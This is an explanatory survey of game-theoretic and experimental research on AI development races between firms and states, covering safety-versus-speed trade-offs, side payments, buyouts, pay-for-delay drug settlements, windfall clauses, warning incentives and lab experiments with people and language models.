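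Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 33%. But imitation favours the strategy that does best against an evenly mixed population. In that population, a safe player averages 25 and an unsafe player averages 112.5 × (1 − p), so safety spreads only if p is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players keep copying a strategy that leaves them all worse off. In a simulation with p at 75%, the population spent 81% of the time in the unsafe state.

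Reciprocity doesn't help when the prize is close. A conditionally safe player starts safe and then copies its opponent, so against an unsafe opponent it falls behind in the first round and never catches up, even though it takes the same risks from the second round on. When the prize is a million steps away, one lost step makes little difference and the benefits earned each round matter most. Copying the opponent then keeps an unsafe player from gaining a lasting advantage, and players act unsafely only 13% to 20% of the time in the cases shown.

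In the distant race, unsafe players who are found out lose their benefit for that round. If this happens often, players do best to stay safe whatever the opponent does, since copying an unsafe opponent would often mean losing the benefit too. If it happens rarely, conditional safety does better.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, extended the analysis to races among many teams and to disasters that strike everyone. When the prize is near, adding teams makes it even harder to pursue safely, because a single unsafe team can win. They also warn that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could make developers behave as if the prize were near, whether or not it is.

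How soon reciprocity fails depends on the strong assumption that a lead of one step out of a hundred secures the whole prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a small lead brings only somewhat higher profits, and the threat of a race can still deter defection. A near prize is dangerous because a defector can build a decisive lead before anyone responds. Whether that can happen depends on how much a small lead is worth as well as on how far away the finish is.

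### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

Detecting violations requires openness, but openness can also make rivals more reckless. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams trade safety for speed. In the extended model, two states have capabilities between 0 and μ, and the higher performer no longer always wins. Its chance of winning follows the logistic formula from the earlier models, applied to the gap in performance, where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time when m is 10, but only 55% when m is 2.

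Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both sides'. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in all three cases. A state that knows nobody's capability is never more reckless, on average, than one that knows only its own, because it cannot tell whether it is the stronger or weaker side and so whether cutting corners would help.

Knowing the rival's capability as well can push either way. Suppose the better performer always wins, μ is 1.44, and a rival's safe victory is worth a tenth as much as one's own. A state with average capability that knows only its own position chooses a 38% level of safety. If both positions are public, the leader's choice depends on the gap:

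| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's level of safety | Follower's level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.18 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.72 | 80% | 8% |

States that discover they are level take no precautions, while a state with a long lead can be careful. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is. At lower values of m, rivals that know they are close gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly become more careful. In the paper's main example, openness reduces overall risk when m is below about 6 and increases it above that.

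The paper illustrates this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer that a bomb was within reach, and the work had become secret, expensive and fast. The pattern fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would by itself explain much of the haste. The paper's example of secrecy preventing a race is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

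States in this model choose once and cannot make agreements, so information cannot help them keep one, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out. A developer under an agreement mainly needs to know whether its rival has sped up, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that information helps restraint. But evidence that a rival is complying may also reveal that it is close behind. Openness seems safest when it comes with an agreement, and riskiest when nearly level rivals learn about each other without one.

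### When racing and restraint are both equilibria

In the middle region of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a firm at the safety threshold has a small lead over its rival. If it races at once, it earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it holds to the threshold until the rival catches up and the rival then races, it earns 0.3396. If the rival paces after catching up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Waiting risks a loss of 1.5% for a possible gain of about 7%, so the leader should wait if it thinks the rival is more than 17% likely to pace too.

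The model does not determine whether the leader will have that much confidence. Gan's agreement has the same gap, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both countries sign, even when monitoring is good enough to deter a breach. A country that expects its partner to cheat does better by cheating too.

Theorists have proposed ways to choose between equilibria. Under the fifty-fifty test from the basic game, the leader in this example would wait. In the evolutionary model, imitation helps select the equilibrium, but that model describes a population of 100 that learns by copying, not two governments or a handful of companies. Governments and companies can also talk to each other, remember past conduct and watch for signs of good faith, none of which has a fixed value in the equations. Theorists therefore can't determine whether a company's executives have the 17% confidence that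 the calculation requires.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* makes such confidence part of the game. Stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that the other has stopped after a random delay. Each also suspects that its rival may be a type that would never stop. If that suspicion is strong, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. If it is weak enough, a firm does better by stopping first when its rival seems likely to hold out, and two reasonable firms are no longer certain to race forever.

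Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can discourage firms from stopping, unless the delay becomes short enough. In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, but stopping together would be so valuable that both may still do it. With an average detection delay of 3 time units, the firms can stop together. With a delay of 1, each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, since that proof would arrive soon, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes attractive only when the delay falls below about 0.56, because a willing rival would notice and follow quickly.

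## Paying a rival to slow down

An executive who doubts that a rival will hold back can offer it a side payment for going slow, a reward that the basic game lacks. In that game with D = 0, if a developer's rival is going slow, the developer lowers its own payoff by 20 and raises the rival's by 40 when it goes slow instead of racing. If the rival paid the developer between 20 and 40 to go slow, both would do better than if the developer had raced.

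The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960 with the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and do more damage than the rancher gains. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) explains that the farmer has a reason to pay the rancher to let fewer cattle stray, even if the law allows them to roam. Under Coase's assumptions of clear rights, costless bargaining and the same information on both sides, bargaining leads to the efficient result whichever side the law favors. In a technology race, each developer is both rancher and farmer, since each does damage by racing and suffers from the other's speed.

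### Three schemes

#### Promises in both directions

Suppose each developer promises to pay the other an amount t if the other goes slow. If both go slow, the payments cancel and each still gets 47.5. If one races while the other goes slow, the racing developer pays t and gets 67.5 − t, and the slow developer gets 7.5 + t. If both race, nobody pays and each gets 30.

Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when 67.5 − t is no more than 47.5, so t must be at least 20. Between 20 and 22.5, the game is a stag hunt, because both racing is also an equilibrium. Above 22.5, a slow developer facing a racer gets more than 30, so going slow is dominant. If both developers go slow, neither pays anything on net, and they only need to believe that the promises are binding.

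#### A share of the prize

The winner could instead give the loser a fraction s of the prize. If one developer races, there is a 75% chance that no disaster happens, and the racer then wins nine times in ten. Its expected payoff is

75 × (0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s) = 67.5 − 60s,

and the slow developer's is 7.5 + 60s. Sharing a fraction s therefore has the same effect as mutual promises of 60s. A share of one third makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, and a share of more than three eighths makes it dominant.

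| A developer's position | No payments | Promise of 21, or a 35% share | Promise of 24, or a 40% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Races, the other goes slow | 67.5 | 46.5 | 43.5 |
| Goes slow, the other races | 7.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| Both race | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A promise to pay a rival for restraint works only as well as the developers can tell whether that rival is racing. But to divide a prize, they only need to know who won and how much the prize is worth.

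Both schemes work with smaller transfers when the racers fear disaster. At D = 50, a promise of 10 or a share of one sixth is enough to make going slow an equilibrium, and going slow is dominant when the promise exceeds 15 or the share exceeds one quarter.

#### A buyout

One developer can also pay the other to leave the race. The remaining developer then has no rival, so it goes slowly. If the chance of disaster is still 5%, its expected payoff before the payment is 95. Each would have expected 30 from racing, so the one leaving should accept any payment above 30, and the one staying should pay up to 65. At a price of 47.5, midway between those limits, each developer gets 47.5, the same as under mutual restraint.

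Two racing developers have a combined expected payoff of 60, while a lone slow developer has an expected payoff of 95. The gain of 35 comes entirely from cutting the chance of disaster from 40% to 5%.

### Whether rivals would make the right promises

Charness and colleagues had participants play three versions of the prisoner's dilemma in nine laboratory sessions of 16 people each. In six sessions, each player first made a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating, and both saw the promises before deciding whether to cooperate. Players cooperated 43% to 68% of the time in these sessions, compared with 11% to 18% in sessions without promises. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, promises raised cooperation from 26% to 50%.

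Cooperation was most common when the two players promised the same amount. It was also more common when the payments narrowed the gap between the players' rewards than when they widened it. A deal between unequal competitors may therefore fail if it leaves the leader even further ahead, even though both sides would gain from it. Although the experimenters enforced every promise, players still defected in about a third or more of their choices.

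The theory behind the experiment also predicts that players will promise between 20 and 22.5, given the payoffs of the basic game. Below 20, the rival would rather race. A developer that has promised more than 22.5 could promise slightly less and its rival would still go slow. The two sides would therefore tend to settle on promises that make restraint an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, so they would still need some trust.

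A promise to pay a rival for slowing down depends only on what the rival does. *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) lets players promise any payment that depends on what both of them do. It finds that the outcome is not always efficient, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing, because a player may prefer to use its money to gain an advantage over its rival.

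In the basic game, a developer could race while paying its rival slightly more than 22.5 to go slow. It would keep almost 45, which is less than the 47.5 it would get from mutual restraint. If a lone racer creates a 15% chance of disaster instead of 25%, it expects 76.5 before any payment, and its slow rival expects 8.5. The rival will then go slow for just over 21.5, leaving the racer with almost 55, which is more than it would get from mutual restraint.

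The rival cannot prevent this with a generous promise of its own, because the developer can promise to hand back whatever it receives. Each developer can therefore secure almost 55 for itself. Their combined payoff is at most 95, which they reach when both go slow, so no set of promises can keep both slow and give each what it can secure. They would first need to agree on a common rule and give up the freedom to make other offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that players who take turns making offers can sustain some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers cannot.

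### What can go wrong with a deal

#### A winner that does not pay

Prize sharing requires the winner to give up a large sum when it no longer needs the loser's cooperation. If both developers think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay, the promised share must double from one third to two thirds for restraint to remain an equilibrium. If they think the chance is less than one third, even promising the whole prize is not enough.

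Charness and colleagues point to property sales and construction, where parties often leave money with a neutral third party until both have done what they agreed. Two AI companies could do the same for a payment of ordinary size, but they could not deposit a third of a prize worth far more than everything they own today. And if the prize is military superiority, the winner may be stronger than any court or government that would have to enforce the payment.

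A rival that is bought out with a single payment may be tempted to spend the money on computing power and rejoin the race. Paying in instalments reduces this risk, because the rival loses the remaining instalments if it rejoins.

#### A prize that money cannot match

Suppose half the prize is money and the other half is military dominance, which the winner cannot share. If the winner gives the loser a fraction s of the money, a lone racer's expected payoff is 67.5 − 30s. Restraint is an equilibrium only if the loser gets at least two thirds of the money, and a dominant strategy only if the loser gets more than three quarters. If less than a third of the prize is money, even giving the loser all of it would not make restraint an equilibrium.

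States might still bargain over things other than money, such as territory, trade or limits on how the winner may use the technology. But a government that thinks it would lose its independence if it lost the race has little reason to accept money that the winner could later take back.

#### Newcomers and threats

A developer that pays one rival to leave may attract others who want to be paid. Suppose a new rival, as strong as the first, appears after each buyout and accepts 30. Racing is worth 30 to the buyer, while paying the rival leaves it with 65, so it pays. It faces the same choice each time because it cannot recover the earlier payments. After three buyouts it has paid 90 for a position worth 95, and a fourth brings the total to 120, a loss of 25. A buyer that foresaw this would refuse the first offer unless something else, such as the cost of catching up, kept newcomers away.

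Sellers also have a reason to appear more likely to win. If a seller could win a race 70% of the time instead of 50%, it would expect 42 from racing and the buyer would expect 18. The possible prices would then run from 42 to 77, and settling halfway again would raise the price from 47.5 to 59.5. The seller would therefore gain by spending up to 12 on speed it never meant to use. The buyer would have the same reason to build up its own speed, and if both did so, the price would return to where it started. Bargaining over a slowdown can thus cause some of the over-investment it was supposed to prevent.

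A developer can also exaggerate its willingness to race. At D = 200, going slow is the dominant strategy, so nobody needs to pay for it. A developer that privately fears disaster this much could pretend to think the danger negligible and demand payment for what it would do anyway. Coase's condition that both sides have the same information rules this out, but rivals in a race rarely meet it.

### Drug makers that pay for delay

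Drug companies have used buyouts in the United States. A company that wants to sell a cheaper generic copy of a brand-name drug argues in court that the brand-name maker's patent is invalid or doesn't cover its product. A company accused of infringing a patent usually pays to settle the case, but in a "pay-for-delay" deal the patent holder pays the accused generic maker, which agrees to stay off the market for some years.

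Made-up figures show why both sides agree. Suppose the brand-name maker earns 100 a year without competition. If the generic arrives, prices fall, and the brand-name maker earns 40 and the generic maker 15. Any payment to the generic maker between 15 and 60 a year leaves both better off than competing. The gain comes from the higher prices that patients and insurers pay, whereas in the basic game it comes from avoiding a disaster.

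#### The AndroGel settlement

The U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) concerns AndroGel, a brand-name drug made by Solvay Pharmaceuticals. Solvay obtained a patent in 2003. Later that year, a company now called Actavis applied to sell a generic version, and Paddock later did the same. Par shared Paddock's legal costs in return for part of any profit. Solvay sued Actavis and Paddock. Thirty months later, the Food and Drug Administration approved Actavis's product, but in 2006 all the companies settled.

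Actavis agreed not to sell its generic until 31 August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, unless another company brought one out sooner. Paddock and Par made roughly similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay Paddock a total of $12 million, Par a total of $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The yearly payments would have given Actavis a continuing reason to keep to the agreement.

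The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, argued that the services had little value and that Solvay was paying its rivals not to compete. The FTC sued in 2009 and lost in two lower courts. The appeals court reasoned that a valid patent would have kept the generics out for even longer, so the deal kept out no competitor that the patent would have let in.

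The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to three. The patent might have been invalid, and the settlement ended the lawsuit that would have decided the question. The majority thought a large payment with no good explanation can itself be a sign that the patent is weak. Patent holders could still settle by letting the generic manufacturer enter the market before the patent expires, without paying it to wait.

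The court did not ban these deals outright. It told judges to use the "rule of reason", under which they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its possible justifications. A company may therefore not know whether its deal is legal until a court has examined it.

#### How well the payments worked

The FTC staff study *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) calls the deals "win-win" for the companies and says generic prices can be as much as 90% lower than brand-name prices. When it announced the study, the FTC (2010) estimated that the deals cost consumers $3.5 billion a year. It found no settlements that combined payment with delay in 2004, but 19 in the 2009 financial year. The number rose from 28 in 2011 to 40 in 2012, according to PYMNTS's *US 2012 pay-for-delay pharma deals cost consumers billions says FTC report*. In nearly half of those 40, the brand-name company paid by promising not to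 sell its own generic in competition with the rival's, which a ban only on cash payments would not have prevented.

The FTC reported in 2013 that settlements with a payment delayed the generic by an average of 17 months more than settlements without one. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs were involved, since a company has more reason to pay when its patent is weak or its sales are large. The FTC's $3.5 billion figure is also an estimate, made while the agency was fighting these deals in court. But the companies evidently thought delay was worth buying. *Top Twenty Pay For Delay Drugs* (2013), a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG, quotes a remark reportedly made by the head of Cephalon about a deal that delayed generic versions of its drug Provigil: "That’s $4 billion in sales that no one expected."

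American drug law also made newcomers less of a problem for brand-name companies. The first generic maker to challenge a patent can earn 180 days in which no other generic may compete with it. If it gives up that right, nobody else gets it. Later challengers therefore have less to gain, and they may have to wait about 30 months for approval if the patent holder sues. By paying the first challenger, a brand-name company removed the rival most likely to enter soon. Rivals still had an incentive to enter in order to be paid. *FTC v. Actavis*, an opinion article in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, criticizes these payments for encouraging many weak challenges, some without merit.

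#### What the law means for a technology race

The appeals court that sided with Solvay accepted that competition law usually forbids paying a potential competitor to stay out of a market, but it made an exception because Solvay had a patent. An AI company that paid a rival to stop would normally have no patent covering the whole field, so even this court's reasoning would not have protected it.

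Unlike a drug maker, the company could argue that the deal made a disaster less likely. The rule of reason allows justifications, but the drug cases don't show how a judge would treat this one. The buyout might both reduce danger and create a monopoly, and a company interested only in the monopoly would give the same public explanation. Mutual promises or a shared prize would leave more competitors in the market, but they are still agreements between rivals to compete less hard. A payment between governments would avoid competition law, but making the winner pay would be a harder problem.

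### Proposals for AI

#### Rewards and penalties

An outside body can change the payoffs without asking the rivals to pay each other. In the basic game, either a reward of 20 for going slow or a fine of 20 for racing makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. The rewards cost 40 in total when both developers comply, while the fine costs only the expense of checking if nobody races.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, set out a plan for studying incentives in AI races. They distinguish between incentives provided by an institution and those that teams give one another. A team might reward a careful rival by sharing knowledge with it, or punish a careless one by cutting it off or damaging its reputation. They also mention cyberattacks as a possible punishment. Sharing knowledge would speed up the careful team, which would partly undo the restraint being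 rewarded.

In earlier research, a policy of "first carrot, then stick" established cooperation better than rewards or punishments alone. Under this policy, an institution pays rewards while few players cooperate, then switches to punishment once most do. One advantage is lower cost, because the institution pays for rewards when there are few people to reward and for punishment when there are few to punish.

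In a 2021 paper, Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Francisco Santos applied rewards and penalties to their own race model. They found that punishment can slow unsafe developers but can also hold back innovation when the risk is low enough for speed to be worthwhile. Rewards for safe conduct avoided this problem in several of their scenarios, but someone has to fund the rewards and make them large enough to compete with the prize.

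Competitors can also agree in advance on the compensation that a defector will owe. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models cooperation in general and finds that such agreements can sustain substantial cooperation if the cost of arranging them stays within certain limits. The compensation serves the same purpose as the promises in the basic game, where a racer owes its slow rival t. But the loser of a winner-take-all race may be unable to collect it.

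#### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" to distribute the benefits of AI for the common good. Before anyone knew who would win, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

The effect on a race depends on who receives the money. If the winner gives half of the prize to its rival, each developer gets 37.5 when one races alone and 47.5 when both go slow, so neither has a reason to race. If that half goes to the public instead, every payoff is halved when a disaster would cause no further losses (D = 0), and racing is still dominant. When a disaster would cause further losses, the donation helps because there is less to race for. Going slow becomes the better reply to a slow rival at D = 50 instead of 100, and to a racing rival at D = 75 instead of 150.

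Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, treats the clause as an equal split between leader and follower. In Tan's model, which Kapelko builds on, the split must indeed be almost equal, and the loser's share must rise from nearly 48% to nearly 49% if D doubles from 500 to 1,000. In the basic game a worse disaster lowers the necessary share, but in Tan's model each state expects somebody to deploy regardless of what it does itself. Kapelko objects that such a clause needs an outside body to enforce it, and no authority has that power over the whole world.

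#### A matchmaker that charges a fee

Kapelko's alternative is a voluntary organisation that would help AI labs find and arrange deals to share computing power, data and discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal and use the money to fund AI safety research. Labs would join because finding a partner, settling the terms and checking compliance themselves would cost more than the fee. A lab that bypassed the organisation to save the fee would lose access to later deals.

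Nobody in this scheme is paid to slow down, and the deals bring AGI closer. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the expected damage from the time lost. This is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. The fee rises in proportion to the size of the disaster, D, but the labs' gain from sharing resources does not. If D is large enough, the fee exceeds that gain and the labs will refuse the deal, which prevents the extra speed but leaves the safety fund empty.

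If the fund does fill up, its research makes deployment safer until no state has a reason to deploy at an expected loss. With Tan's figures of D = 500 and an investment of 10, this requires the chance that the system is safe to exceed 99.75% if the loser keeps 10% of the prize, or 98.5% if the loser keeps 30%. In a pure winner-take-all race, where the loser keeps nothing, the fund cannot solve the problem because any remaining danger is too much.

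The money may also speed up the race. Some safety research, such as work on how AI systems function internally, can help developers make them more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work advances capabilities, arranging more deals never makes the scheme succeed. In a stricter version of the model, even a small contribution to capabilities makes the scheme fail when the volume of deals becomes very large. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure how much each project advances capabilities and fund only those below a limit. It would also have to start well before AI became powerful, and governments with their own AI programmes could ignore it.

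#### Paying for warnings

A payment for responsible behaviour can also make other competitors speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also gives a rival reason to think the lab is ahead and to speed up.

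Ding cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased AI model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published direct evidence of the AI model's abilities, which Ding's game-theoretic model leaves out.

In Ding's worked example, 70% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks the warning lab is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Advanced labs lose more when a rival chases them, so they stay silent more often. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence that a lab is advanced than a compulsory one. The rival speeds up just often enough to keep the share of advanced labs among those that warn at 60%, where it does equally well whether or not it speeds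 up.

A reward for warnings upsets this balance. More labs give warnings, including more advanced ones, and the rival speeds up more often until the proportion is back at 60%. Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but each time the rival speeds up, the chance rises by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk only while fewer than 75% of them make the rival speed up.

| Reward for a warning | Chance that a warning speeds up the rival | Change in the overall chance of an accident, in percentage points |
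|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.73 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.20 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

A modest reward nearly doubles the benefit of public warnings, but a reward above 4.20 makes them worse than no warnings. All these changes are small compared with the overall chance of an accident, which is 3.6% without warnings. The figures are invented, so they don't show how large a real reward should be. If the lab itself had enough to lose from an accident, even a small reward would raise the risk.

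Warnings without a reward are safer because a lab whose only motive is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it will not issue a warning that makes the accident more likely. Payment, or any other private benefit such as publicity, removes that assurance.

Ding proposes letting labs warn defenders confidentially as well as publicly, with the same reward for both. In an example with a reward of 3.25, the chance that a public warning speeds up the rival falls from 61% to 8%. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.16 percentage points, even though Ding assumes that a confidential report gives only two thirds as much protection as a public one. This works only if the body that receives the confidential reports keeps them secret from the rival.

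## Experiments with people and language models

Most of the models so far describe competitors who work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have used laboratory patent races to test whether people behave this way for more than two decades. The two 2026 experiments, one with people and one with language models, added a danger to the race.

### A race for two pounds

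In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, which gives an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

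Players also earned points in every round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe was faster and also earned a player 1.4 more points per round than Safe, whatever the other player did.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. Losers kept the points they had earned in each round.

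The table shows what a player can expect when both players stick to one choice for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the dominant strategy, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who both choose Safe, so they gain nothing from restraint. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt.

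Players do better if they can switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% risk, so the player expects about 99 points instead of 59. This means that two players who always choose Safe are not in equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at a 90% maximum risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other's last move.

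At 90%, a player can also do better by losing. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points for certain. A player who chooses Unsafe from the start ties the race but has an expected total of 6.8 points.

#### The planned tests

The experimenters publicly registered their predictions before collecting data, so they could not fit their hypotheses to the results. They predicted that people would play Safe more often with a 90% maximum than a 60% one. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks, measured before the race by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

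The data supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 338 people, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they would race. Given the sample size, a big difference between the two risk levels is unlikely, but the analysis could have missed a small one.

The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and its difference from the other groups is only just statistically significant. The difference may also partly reflect who took part. The groups played on different dates, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The groups no longer differ clearly in the analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

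People were far less sensitive to danger than the theory predicts. In the experiment's accompanying evolutionary model, when players strongly imitate successful strategies, almost all of them choose Unsafe at a 10% or 60% risk and almost none do at 90%. To match what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han made imitation 200 times weaker. The model then fits the data largely because its players barely respond to the payoffs. A player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches to it only 62% of the time.

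#### Patterns found afterwards

After finding no support for either prediction, the experimenters searched the data for other patterns. These exploratory findings need confirmation from a new experiment, because searching for many possible patterns can turn up some by chance.

The clearest result was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong). For someone who had just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the chance of choosing Unsafe rises to 65% after a rival's Unsafe move. The registered analysis, which allows each pair its own typical level of Unsafe play, gives a weaker link, with a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057), or 57% in the same example. Part of the association may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs. Still, many earlier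 experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas found that people copy their opponent's last move, which makes this result more credible.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, being a full step ahead lowers Unsafe play from 50% to about 43% (p = 0.048), but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is an increase. In the simpler versions, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because choosing Unsafe had put them ahead.

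Even without fear, a laggard in this game has a reason to choose Unsafe. Someone who expects to lose faces no setback and earns 1.4 points more per round by doing so. A leader in a nine-round race with a 60% maximum gives up about 7 points of expected winnings to gain the same 1.4 points. Self-interest alone should therefore have produced a much stronger effect than the experimenters found.

The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would slow down to prevent a disaster that strikes everyone, or whether they would stop holding back because a rival had already created the danger.

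### Leaders and laggards in patent races

Earlier laboratory races involved no danger but tested the predictions about leaders and laggards more directly. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) used Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap closes. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted. A wide gap also did not leave only one player competing. Tied players invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they advanced, so the tie may not have been the reason.

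In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) got results much closer to theory. Their race followed the leapfrogging model by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which players race hard when they are level, and a player two or more steps behind quits, which lets the leader slow down. If both players invested, each also gained an extra step from the other's research, but this doesn't change the model's predictions.

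Tied players did invest the most and followers the least, and players who started ahead won more often. But players still wasted effort in races with unequal starts, where theory predicts no waste. Probably either some followers kept investing when they should have quit, or some leaders kept investing heavily when they no longer needed to. Each participant played ten races, and their choices moved closer to the predictions in the second half of the session.

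Luck may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Progress in Zizzo's race was uncertain, which makes it harder for players to learn what works. In Kassab and Xie's race, the same investments always brought the same progress.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, studied races that continue after each prize. In their theory, small changes in the payoffs determine whether rivals keep competing or one becomes entrenched as leader. Their players responded much less to these changes than the theory predicts. In most versions of the experiment, one player became entrenched, and players invested most when they were close together. The results fit a version of the theory in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, much as the AI race fits a model with weak imitation.

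Laggards tended to ease off in Kassab and Xie's patent races, while Fernández Domingos and Han report that laggards took more risks in their AI race. The two findings are compatible because speed costs money in a patent race but earned extra points in the AI race. A real laboratory can speed up by buying more computing power, which is expensive, so a laggard may give up on it, or by skipping safety tests, which saves money.

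In another patent-race experiment, as Kassab and Xie describe it, Silipo (2005) let players choose between joint and independent research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with a gap between them, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This matches his model's prediction and supports the more general worry that an agreement is weakest when a defector could win before anyone has time to respond.

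### Language models in the same race

Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including both experimenters from the human study, ran the two-player AI race with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 30 races each. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. It was 56% for people.

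Responses to danger differed as much as the averages did. The table shows the rate of Unsafe play at each maximum risk, alongside the evolutionary model's prediction under strong imitation. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
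| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 switched most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. In both conditions, its usual choice was the one that earns two players the most when they choose alike.

#### As stand-ins for people

Running a language model is cheaper than paying hundreds of participants, so researchers have an incentive to use models as substitutes. GPT-5.4-nano's average is within two points of the human average, and like people it responds little to risk, but its individual races are different. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves and found 11 common patterns. People followed all 11, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A researcher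 who replaced people with either model would get the wrong mix of strategies, which is a problem because one reckless competitor can affect a race more than average behaviour does.

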